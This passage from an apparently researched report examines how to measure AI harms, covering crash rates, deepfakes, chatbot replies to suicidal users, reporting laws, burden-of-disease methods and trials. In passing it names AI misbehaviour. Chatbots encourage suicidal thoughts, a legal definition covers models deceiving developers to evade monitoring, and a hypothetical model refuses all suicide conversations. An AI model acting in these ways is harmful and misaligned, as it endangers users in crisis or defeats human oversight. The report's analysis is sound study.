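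The researchers also used the mileage reports to calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, cars drove themselves 23.4 million miles in California and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents per month barely changed. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, but if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

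Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, accounts for the number of incidents. Their figures give this plausible idea little support. They divided incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. They also used the AIID count, which they had just found to be nearly unrelated to collisions. A fall in news stories per mile could reflect safer cars or less press interest.

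They propose to fix this by having experts interpret the data. They tried this themselves by setting aside Tesla cars, which a human driver supervises, and reading the individual reports from California. This let them identify the main changes in the industry, such as the arrival of the robotaxi company Waymo and the entry and exit of Cruise. This is a sensible way to use the reports, but the researchers already knew the collision data, so the exercise does not show that an independent panel would have reached the same view.

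### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the amount of use

Most AI harms have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI. There is no register of how many deepfakes people make, so as a substitute they added up the stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved the value of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of fashion.

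They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the association was not statistically significant.

After both adjustments, the incident rate rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. The change persisted when the researchers varied the half-life of the stars and other settings, so it does not depend on one arbitrary choice.

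However, changing those settings cannot show whether stars are a good measure of use. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a phone app adds no star on GitHub. In the last eight months of data, recorded incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted rate was back near its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether the risk per use had fallen or the denominator had grown too fast.

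Under the six-phase rules, the current phase was "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that outside intervention had structurally reduced the risk.

### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question rather than a database. The question specifies a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence.

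One scheme sorts evidence into four tiers. The top tier is for direct measurements of the harm, such as those in a crash register. The second is for estimates that combine several partial sources, and the third is for expert judgement. In the fourth, no estimate is given because the experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

Comparing the two periods puts a harm in one of four groups. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the harm is "unclassifiable".

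Their main example is the number of conversations per year in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it from partial sources.

The central figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The table shows the calculation for the first and last months of the study. The weekly numbers of conversations are this report's own calculations from the researchers' inputs.

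| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Users in the United States (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| US users of all chatbots, based on ChatGPT's share of web traffic | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations per week with signs of suicidal intent (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share that get an undesired response | 60% | 8% |
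| Undesired responses per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The researchers also used OpenAI data to estimate the share of undesired responses. They put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's comparison of several of its models on difficult conversations about suicide.

Across all months, there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and 2.4 million of them got an undesired response. In 2025, there were about 12 million, and 4 million got an undesired response. The share fell from 0.60 to 0.33, so harm per exposure in 2025 was 0.33/0.60 = 0.55 of its 2024 level. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives the correct result.) The total number of undesired responses still rose by about two thirds, because use grew faster than the models improved.

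Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the harm as "mitigating", but warn that the label can hide a large and growing total. Yearly totals can also hide an improvement. Most of the 4 million undesired responses in 2025 came before the August change in models. By the end of the year, the weekly number was slightly below that of January 2024 (last row of the table), although seven times as many Americans were using chatbots.

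The estimate rests on several strong assumptions:

- The 0.15% that OpenAI reported in October 2025 holds for both years, for Americans as well as users worldwide, and for other companies' chatbots.
- Each such user has one relevant conversation a week.
- ChatGPT's share of web traffic equals its share of users, and few people use more than one chatbot.
- Models respond to ordinary users as they did in OpenAI's test of difficult conversations.
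- Teenagers get the same responses as adults, and users of companion apps the same as users of ChatGPT.

The assumption about difficult conversations probably inflates the totals, since a model that fails 60% of hard cases may fail a much smaller share of easy ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that errors of this kind matter less for a trend, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. But the error may not have stayed the same, because ChatGPT's market share fell during the study and the results increasingly depend on how well OpenAI's figures apply to its competitors.

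The 0.55 also rests on less independent evidence than the long calculation suggests. The researchers multiplied exposure by the share of undesired responses to calculate harm, then divided harm by exposure again. Most of the data on users and markets therefore cancelled out, leaving little more than an average of OpenAI's own test results. If the company graded its models too leniently, the apparent improvement would be too large.

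A simulation that allowed for uncertainty gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The researchers chose its margins of error by rough judgement, so the decimals mean little.

"Harm" here means a bad response, not an injury. Converting 4 million responses into DALYs would require knowing how many of them caused users to act differently.

The method works better with official data. American regulators received reports of 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers extrapolated from industry figures and Waymo's announcements.

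### Harms that nobody could classify

Mengesha and colleagues abandoned three other questions, including one about AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. In a major industry report, data breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The fall may reflect only a change in which organisations supplied data. No source counted failed attacks.

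Some people have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system picked out the wrong person. Campaigners have documented about two such cases a year in the United States. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of the country's searches.

The last was deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and some 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body, so the true number of cases could be 20 times as high. It was impossible to tell whether scams were succeeding more often, because the number of people scammers approach is unknown.

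Crime is especially hard to measure in this way because offenders conceal both their attempts and their tools. Misuse by malicious actors accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compiled. For 1,706 of these, the records don't include the name of any company that supplied or deployed the system.

### Who must report what

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, as collision reports do for self-driving cars. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the reporting duties in the main AI laws.

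| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
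| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours |

The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of casualties or damage. Only the fourth can occur before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially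 increases catastrophic risk.

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident under California or New York law. The EU definition is broader and includes deaths to which an AI system contributed indirectly. But a company can report a death only if it learns of the death and someone suspects that the chatbot contributed.

The public may not see the reports either. EU reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them. The American laws don't require developers to publish their incident reports.

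Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors care about losses to the company, and many people harmed by AI have no way to cause such losses. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to these filings and found that half belonged to a type of risk the company had never mentioned. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

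### Health advice that leaves no trace

Health advice is the clearest gap for connecting AI to the burden of disease. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information in March 2026.

A case report describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors heard about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the model had told him.

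This case became known because the poisoning was so unusual that the doctors published it. An ordinary error would probably go unrecorded. If a chatbot tells a woman that her chest pain is indigestion and she has a heart attack a week later, her hospital records heart disease. She may not connect the heart attack to the chatbot's advice, and if she dies, there may be nobody left who knows she asked.

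Health advice from a chatbot leaves less evidence than other health advice. A doctor writes notes, and a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, which regulators combine with others to find patterns. A chatbot conversation normally stays between the user and the company. DeVerna and colleagues found no comparable channel for reporting harm from AI health advice, and AI companies give independent researchers no direct access to the conversations.

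Benefits go unrecorded too. If the chatbot had told the woman to call an ambulance and she had survived, her case would not appear in any AI database either. Incident records alone therefore cannot show whether AI health advice increases or reduces the burden of heart disease.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to access their own health conversations so they can show them to a doctor. They also want companies to report harmful exchanges and let independent researchers study how the models perform. Such access would need strict privacy rules, because the conversations contain symptoms and diagnoses that could interest insurers and advertisers. Publishing the number of health conversations would expose much less, and it would supply the missing denominator for calculating a rate of harm. OpenAI's 0.15% figure shows that a company can publish this kind of statistic without releasing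 any conversations.

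## How much harm can be attributed to AI?

Nobody has estimated how many DALYs AI systems cause or prevent. A method exists, and GBD uses it in every round for risks such as smoking and air pollution. But applying it to AI requires a reliable estimate of how much a person's chance of falling ill or dying changes because of contact with an AI system, and there isn't one yet. The trials so far are small and short, and it is hard to separate cause from effect in the surveys. For mental health, it is still unclear whether chatbots do more harm than good.

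### How GBD links burden to a risk factor

GBD estimates attributable burden by a method called comparative risk assessment, which compares the present burden with what it would be at the safest possible level of exposure. By this method, the 88 risk factors accounted for 1.27 billion DALYs in 2023. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* describes four inputs:

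- exposure, meaning how many people have contact with the risk and how much;
- relative risk, meaning how many times as likely an outcome is among exposed people as among otherwise similar people who are not exposed;
- the safest level of exposure that is theoretically possible, which is zero for smoking but not for every risk;
- the total burden of each disease or injury that the risk affects.

The calculation is short if people are either exposed or not and the safest level is zero. Let p be the share of people exposed and RR the relative risk. If unexposed people have a risk of r, exposed people have a risk of r × RR, and the average over the whole population is r(1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure, everyone's risk would be r. The share of the burden that would disappear is called the population attributable fraction (PAF):

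PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose that 10% of people use chatbots and that this raises their risk of self-harm by 5%, a relative risk of 1.05. (Both numbers are invented.) Then

PAF = 0.1 × 0.05 / (1 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.005 / 1.005 ≈ 0.5%

Self-harm accounts for 35.2 million DALYs worldwide each year, so chatbots would account for about 175,000 of them. That is the same burden as 2,500 to 2,650 deaths at age 20. In the next table, the 10% stays the same and only the relative risk changes.

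| Relative risk among users | PAF | Self-harm DALYs attributable to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.0% | −356,000 |
| 0.95 | −0.5% | −177,000 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.5% | 175,000 |
| 1.10 | 1.0% | 349,000 |

A negative number means that chatbots prevent that much burden. Chatbots would prevent thousands of deaths if the relative risk were 0.95 and cause thousands if it were 1.05, but no ordinary study could detect the difference. A trial with two equal groups would need about 13,000 suicides to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.05. At roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow some 150 million people for a year.

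GBD researchers take their relative risks from more than 3,800 data sources. They look for randomised trials and for cohort studies, which follow people over time, and may use weaker designs where neither is available. They also give the evidence for 256 of the 676 risk-outcome pairs a rating of one to five stars, based on how large the effect remains under a cautious reading of the studies.

None of the 88 risk factors is exposure to AI, social media or any other digital technology, and the collaborators added no new factors in the 2023 round. The closest factor is probably being bullied, since some bullying happens online.

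Even if GBD included AI, AI's share of the burden could not simply be added to the shares of other risks. Suppose a chatbot reassures a smoker that he doesn't need to quit, and he dies of lung cancer. His lost years are attributable to both tobacco and the chatbot, because he might have lived if either had been absent. GBD already adjusts for one risk acting through another in 165 pairings, such as a salty diet damaging the heart by raising blood pressure.

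### What counts as exposure to AI

It is less clear who is exposed to AI than who is exposed to smoking. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is direct and deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from AI systems that affect people whether or not they use AI themselves. For example, someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm put her further down the queue.

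Surveys can measure personal exposure, although the answer depends on the definition. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 17% used AI for health, including symptom checkers and fitness apps. With a relative risk of 1.05, the PAF would be 2.8% for the broad definition and 0.8% for the narrow one. (In practice the relative risk would change too, because asking for a recipe and asking about chest pain carry different dangers.)

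The effects of ambient exposure are harder to measure because there may be hardly anyone unexposed to compare against. Parikh and colleagues suggest using policy changes instead. If a government restricts an algorithm or a company alters its safety filters, researchers can compare health before and after the change, or between places with different rules.

AI can also enter a causal model in four different ways:

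- It is an exposure when it affects health itself, as when daily talks with a companion chatbot change a teenager's mood.
- It is a confounder when it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A study of social media and depression can go wrong if it leaves out the algorithm that selects what each user sees.
- It is a mediator when it passes on the effect of something else. Richer people may be able to afford better AI tools, get better health information from them and make better decisions.
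- It is an effect modifier when it makes another effect stronger or weaker. Good decision support might reduce the danger to patients of having an inexperienced doctor.

The PAF formula above treats AI as an exposure. AI could also be a mediator or an effect modifier, but Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that these roles are still hypotheses with little direct evidence.

Even a well-run study would face two further problems. The first is interference, where one person's use changes another person's risk. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a user whose behaviour alters what an algorithm shows his friends. Deepfakes may be a worse case. Suppose a boy uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate and she becomes depressed. If she doesn't use AI herself, a study comparing users with non-users would count her depression among the non-users, which would make AI look safer.

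The second problem is that the product changes. A developer may update a chatbot several times during a year-long study, and the chatbot also adapts to each user, so two people who "use ChatGPT daily" may have had quite different exposures. A relative risk for smoking from an old cohort can remain useful because cigarettes change slowly, but one for a chatbot could be out of date before researchers publish it.

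Parikh and colleagues outline an example of a proper study, on depression in 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis. Researchers would record chatbot use over 12 months from the teenagers' own reports and from app logs. They would count new cases of depression, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire, and adjust for earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with other teenagers. Leaving out teenagers with a previous diagnosis reduces the risk of mistaking an old illness for an effect of the chatbot, but some risk remains because teenagers may feel low for months before anyone diagnoses them.

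Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Perhaps the closest substitute is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, an internet survey of 20,847 people from every state. Daily AI users reported more depressive symptoms after adjustment for sociodemographic differences. The associations were mostly modest, but among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Even with respondents from every state, an internet survey can miss people who rarely go online, who are also the least likely to use AI. The survey also can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

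### What the trials found

Randomised trials avoid this problem because the researchers decide who does what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants, run jointly by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), explains the design. The researchers told everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice) and a format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice).

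The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the psychosocial outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The trial also could not have produced a relative risk for chatbot use, because it had no group without a chatbot.

Other trials did include people who were not given a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but not at the end. With 183 participants, the trial could have missed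 a small benefit or harm.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a news story from the University of British Columbia, describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

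Two other studies were more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app meant to improve students' well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but faster among those with it. After six weeks, students with the app also reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers included everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they used it, so the result doesn't reflect only the most enthusiastic users.

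The findings may differ partly because the products differ. An app designed to improve students' mental health is a different exposure from an open-ended companion. The effect also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A chatbot could make someone lonelier if it replaces an evening with friends, but do some good for someone who would otherwise have talked to no one.

None of these results can go into the PAF formula for depression or self-harm. The trials lasted two to about six weeks and measured feelings such as loneliness, which is not a GBD cause of burden. Longer trials would be difficult to run because researchers could not realistically keep thousands of people from using chatbots for years. It would also be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might harm them.

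### When distress comes first

Without trials, researchers have to compare people who chose to use chatbots with people who did not, but unhappy people may be more likely to choose chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students using a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations.

An invented example shows how much this can distort an estimate. In a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 are in distress. Those in distress have a 30% chance of becoming depressed within a year, and the rest have a 3% chance. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 40% of the distressed people use it, compared with 10% of the others.

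| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 400 | 600 |
| Other people | 900 | 8,100 |
| New cases of depression | 147 | 423 |
| Risk of depression | 11.3% | 4.9% |

Users are 2.3 times as likely as non-users to become depressed. With 13% of people using the chatbot, the formula gives a PAF of about 15%. A careless analyst would attribute 15% of all depression to the chatbot, even though it caused none. The difference would vanish if the analyst compared distressed users only with distressed non-users. This requires a good measure of distress from before people started using the chatbot.

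Cohort studies can provide such a measure, but their results are mixed. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The participants came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Chatbot use and loneliness could each increase the other. But the result depends on which measure the researchers used, so it is a poor basis for a relative risk.

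A study of 3,843 adolescents by Huang and colleagues points more clearly to distress as the cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that anxiety and depression in that study predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The desire to escape from problems seemed to explain part of the link.

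*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, gives some support to the opposite view. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with later well-being. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at follow-up was associated with lower well-being. Through this indirect path, a user who started one standard deviation above the average intensity of use would end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, a very small difference.

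Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as displacement, meaning that chatbot use takes time away from human company. This is plausible, but they measured all three in the same follow-up survey. Someone who loses a partner might become unhappy, go out less and talk more to a chatbot without the chatbot having caused any of it. The study included only people who had used Character.AI, and 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

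Diel and colleagues searched the literature and found 3,137 articles, of which 119 dealt with harm to mental health from chatbots based on large language models. The table shows how they grouped these articles and what kind of evidence they found.

| Topic | Articles | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harms in general | 32 | All conceptual, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested answers to written scenarios |
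| Overreliance on AI for thinking | 15 | Mixed, including 3 experiments |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 36 | 19 measured correlations at one point in time |
| "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use) | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 test with written scenarios |

The strongest causal evidence is that people who hand mental work to a chatbot do worse on later tasks, but worse performance is not an illness. The evidence for AI psychosis is almost entirely case reports and theory. The cases may still be real, and small studies could easily miss a rare effect, but epidemiologists can't estimate from this evidence how much psychosis AI causes. Diel and colleagues found that researchers had not quantified how chatbots' bad answers affect users in crisis.

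The reviewers did not grade the quality of individual studies, they included preprints, and the raters agreed only moderately on which articles to include (a kappa of 0.44). The reviewers deliberately left out articles about benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good.

### From a bad answer to an injured patient

The rate of bad answers in a test can't substitute for the rate of injuries. The medical benchmark NOHARM shows why, even though it is about as close to real medicine as a test of answers can get. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took 100 cases across ten specialties from real requests that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients.

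For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, where a low rating means that taking the action could hurt the patient and a high rating means that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed it was.

Individual AI models made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

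The 24.6% rate of potential severe harm reflects what might happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, and is not a count of injured patients. An automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it, and a doctor might have filled that gap. The cases were also difficult enough that a generalist had referred them to a specialist, so the error rate in routine care could be quite different.

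Doctors also use only some of what a model recommends. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist doctors write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but often left out the model's good recommendations. Presumably they would ignore some bad recommendations too, although a model's dangerous omissions are harder to catch because a doctor has to notice what is missing.

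Several steps separate a bad answer from an attributable injury:

attributable injuries = consultations × share with a severe error × share where the doctor acts on it × share of those patients who are injured × share who would otherwise have been unharmed

Suppose a model answers a million consultations and 10% of its answers contain a severe error. Doctors act on a fifth of those faulty answers, and 5% of the affected patients are injured, which makes 1,000 injuries. If the doctor would have made the same mistake without AI in 80% of those cases, only 200 injuries are attributable to the model. NOHARM estimates the share of answers with severe errors, but only for one kind of consultation. The other numbers are invented because no study has measured them.

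Research on AI-generated health misinformation has the same gap. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) treat the production of false content, its spread, people's belief in it, changes in their behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes. There is plenty of evidence that AI can produce false content. In one study they describe, researchers used a language model to write 102 misleading articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. There is also some evidence that people believe it. In an experiment with 697 people, participants were more likely to accept false tweets by GPT-3 than false tweets by humans. But Baydili and colleagues found a significant lack of evidence connecting AI misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. Someone may believe a false tweet about a vaccine but still get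 vaccinated because her employer requires it.

### Subtracting the harm that AI prevents

The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study wrote better plans with AI, so their access to it probably reduced the potential for harm overall, even though the model also made mistakes. A count of the mistakes alone gives gross harm. Net harm is what remains after subtracting the harm that AI prevents:

net harm = harm caused − harm prevented

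If the model in the example above caused 200 injuries and prevented 500 by reminding doctors of tests they had forgotten, net harm would be −300 injuries. The relative risk in the PAF formula is already a net figure, because it compares everyone who uses AI with everyone who doesn't. A relative risk of 1 for self-harm could mean either that chatbots affect nobody or that they contribute to a thousand deaths and prevent another thousand.

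Some evidence suggests that AI prevents harm, but it is no stronger than the evidence that it causes harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that a small proportion of companion users have reported that the AI prevented a suicide attempt. Nobody can know what those users would have done otherwise, and surveys leave out people who died after using a chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reviews 31 studies of chatbots for young people, with 29,637 participants. Nineteen of the studies had fewer than 200 participants each, too few to measure an effect on an outcome as rare as suicide.

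Which figure to use depends on the decision. A health ministry considering whether to give every clinic an AI adviser needs the net figure, because the good answers will come with some bad ones. It should compare the adviser with what patients would otherwise get. Even the worst model in NOHARM looks useful compared with no advice at all, but it would look dangerous compared with a specialist who could see the patient the same day.

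The net figure could badly mislead someone choosing what to test. If AI prevented as much self-harm as it caused, net harm would be zero, and a benchmark weighted by net burden would contain no prompts on suicide. Yet a developer might be able to correct the answers that contribute to deaths without losing those that prevent them. Test makers therefore need an estimate of gross harm for each kind of failure.

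They also need the net figure to judge a correction. A model that ended the conversation at any mention of suicide would have a failure rate of zero, but it would also cut off users it could have helped.

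## Which AI harms does a health measure leave out or distort?

Even an accurate estimate of the DALYs attributable to AI would cover only illness, injury and early death. An AI system can cause someone to lose her savings or privacy, or to be detained for a week, without affecting her health. The table sorts some examples by how well DALYs capture them.

| AI harm | Do DALYs capture it? | What they omit |
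|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Well | Damage to property |
| A patient follows bad advice and has a stroke | Well | Medical bills and lost wages |
| A cloned voice tricks a man out of his savings | Partly, if he develops a disorder such as depression | The money, and distress short of a disorder |
| A boy makes a fake nude of a classmate | Partly, if she develops a disorder | The violation, and distress short of a disorder |
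| Police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match | No | The arrest and the time in jail |
| A hiring tool marks down members of a minority | No | The lost jobs and the unequal treatment |
| A chatbot reveals a user's private messages | No | The loss of privacy |
| Fake videos mislead voters | No | The damage to the election |

The harms marked "no" can still make people ill, and a burden estimate would count that illness. In 2018, journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority, relying on software, had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses the case to show how one system can do several kinds of harm. The authority stopped the payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. The software also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority accused immigrants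 disproportionately. A burden estimate could include any depression among the parents but not the debt or the discrimination, so a family in which no one fell ill would add nothing to the estimate, however much it lost.

### A sexual deepfake in DALYs

When a classmate makes a fake nude of a girl and sends it around the school, the burden calculated with the GBD weights for depression depends entirely on what happens to her health.

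| What happens to her | DALYs |
|---|---|
| She never learns that the image exists | 0 |
| She is miserable for months but has no diagnosable disorder | 0 |
| She has mild depression for six months | 0.07 |
| She has moderate depression for six months | 0.20 |
| She has severe depression for six months | 0.33 |

The boy has done the same thing in every row. Good support from her parents or a counsellor might move her up the table, but the image would violate her just as much. The figures also leave out the years the image may stay online and the classmates who kept a copy.

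As an invented example, suppose this happens to 1,000 girls and 200 of them have six months of moderate depression. The total is about 40 DALYs, less than for one death at age 20, and the other 800 girls add nothing to it. A benchmark weighted by burden alone would treat the harm to all 1,000 girls as a smaller problem than a single fatal crash.

GBD's researchers would not regard this as an error, because they set out to measure loss of health, not loss of welfare. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) explains that welfare also depends on a person's preferences, friends and insurance, so the same illness can reduce people's welfare by very different amounts in two countries. Loss of health should be easier to compare.

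The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the older weights to 0.20, and Salomon and colleagues think the narrower definition may be part of the reason. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Someone who cannot have children may grieve for years and still be healthy, like the girl who is miserable but has no disorder.

### Whose judgement, and whose life

The DALY has had critics since the 1990s, and GBD's researchers have accepted some of their objections. For example, they replaced the original panel of health experts with surveys of the public. But it is not obvious that the public should rate conditions most people have never had.

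Salomon and colleagues consider three groups who could judge health conditions. Health professionals know many conditions. Patients know their own condition best, but they may find it hard to compare with others, or may have adapted so well that they underestimate the loss. The argument for asking the public is that policy in a democracy should reflect the public's views. The researchers found that each survey's answers correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh (0.75), and they take this as evidence of common values.

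A high correlation can hide large differences on particular conditions, as the Japanese survey later showed. Public prejudice may also affect the weights. Opioid dependence received a weight as high as 0.64, while the older studies gave drug disorders 0.25 overall. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing disapproval of drug use as well as judging the loss of health.

Patients' reports are a workable alternative, at least for injuries. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, built weights from a standard health questionnaire answered by 29,770 injured people. It is debatable whether adapting to an injury distorts such answers. If most people who lose a leg come to live well, their answers may accurately describe life after that injury.

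Disability-rights critics object that the weights make a disabled person's life worth less. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, aimed this charge at a method that GBD used in the 1990s, the person trade-off. It involved two questions, which for blindness would be:

- How many blind people would have to gain a year of life for this to be worth as much as an extra year for 1,000 healthy people?
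- How many blind people would have to gain their sight for a year for this to be worth as much?

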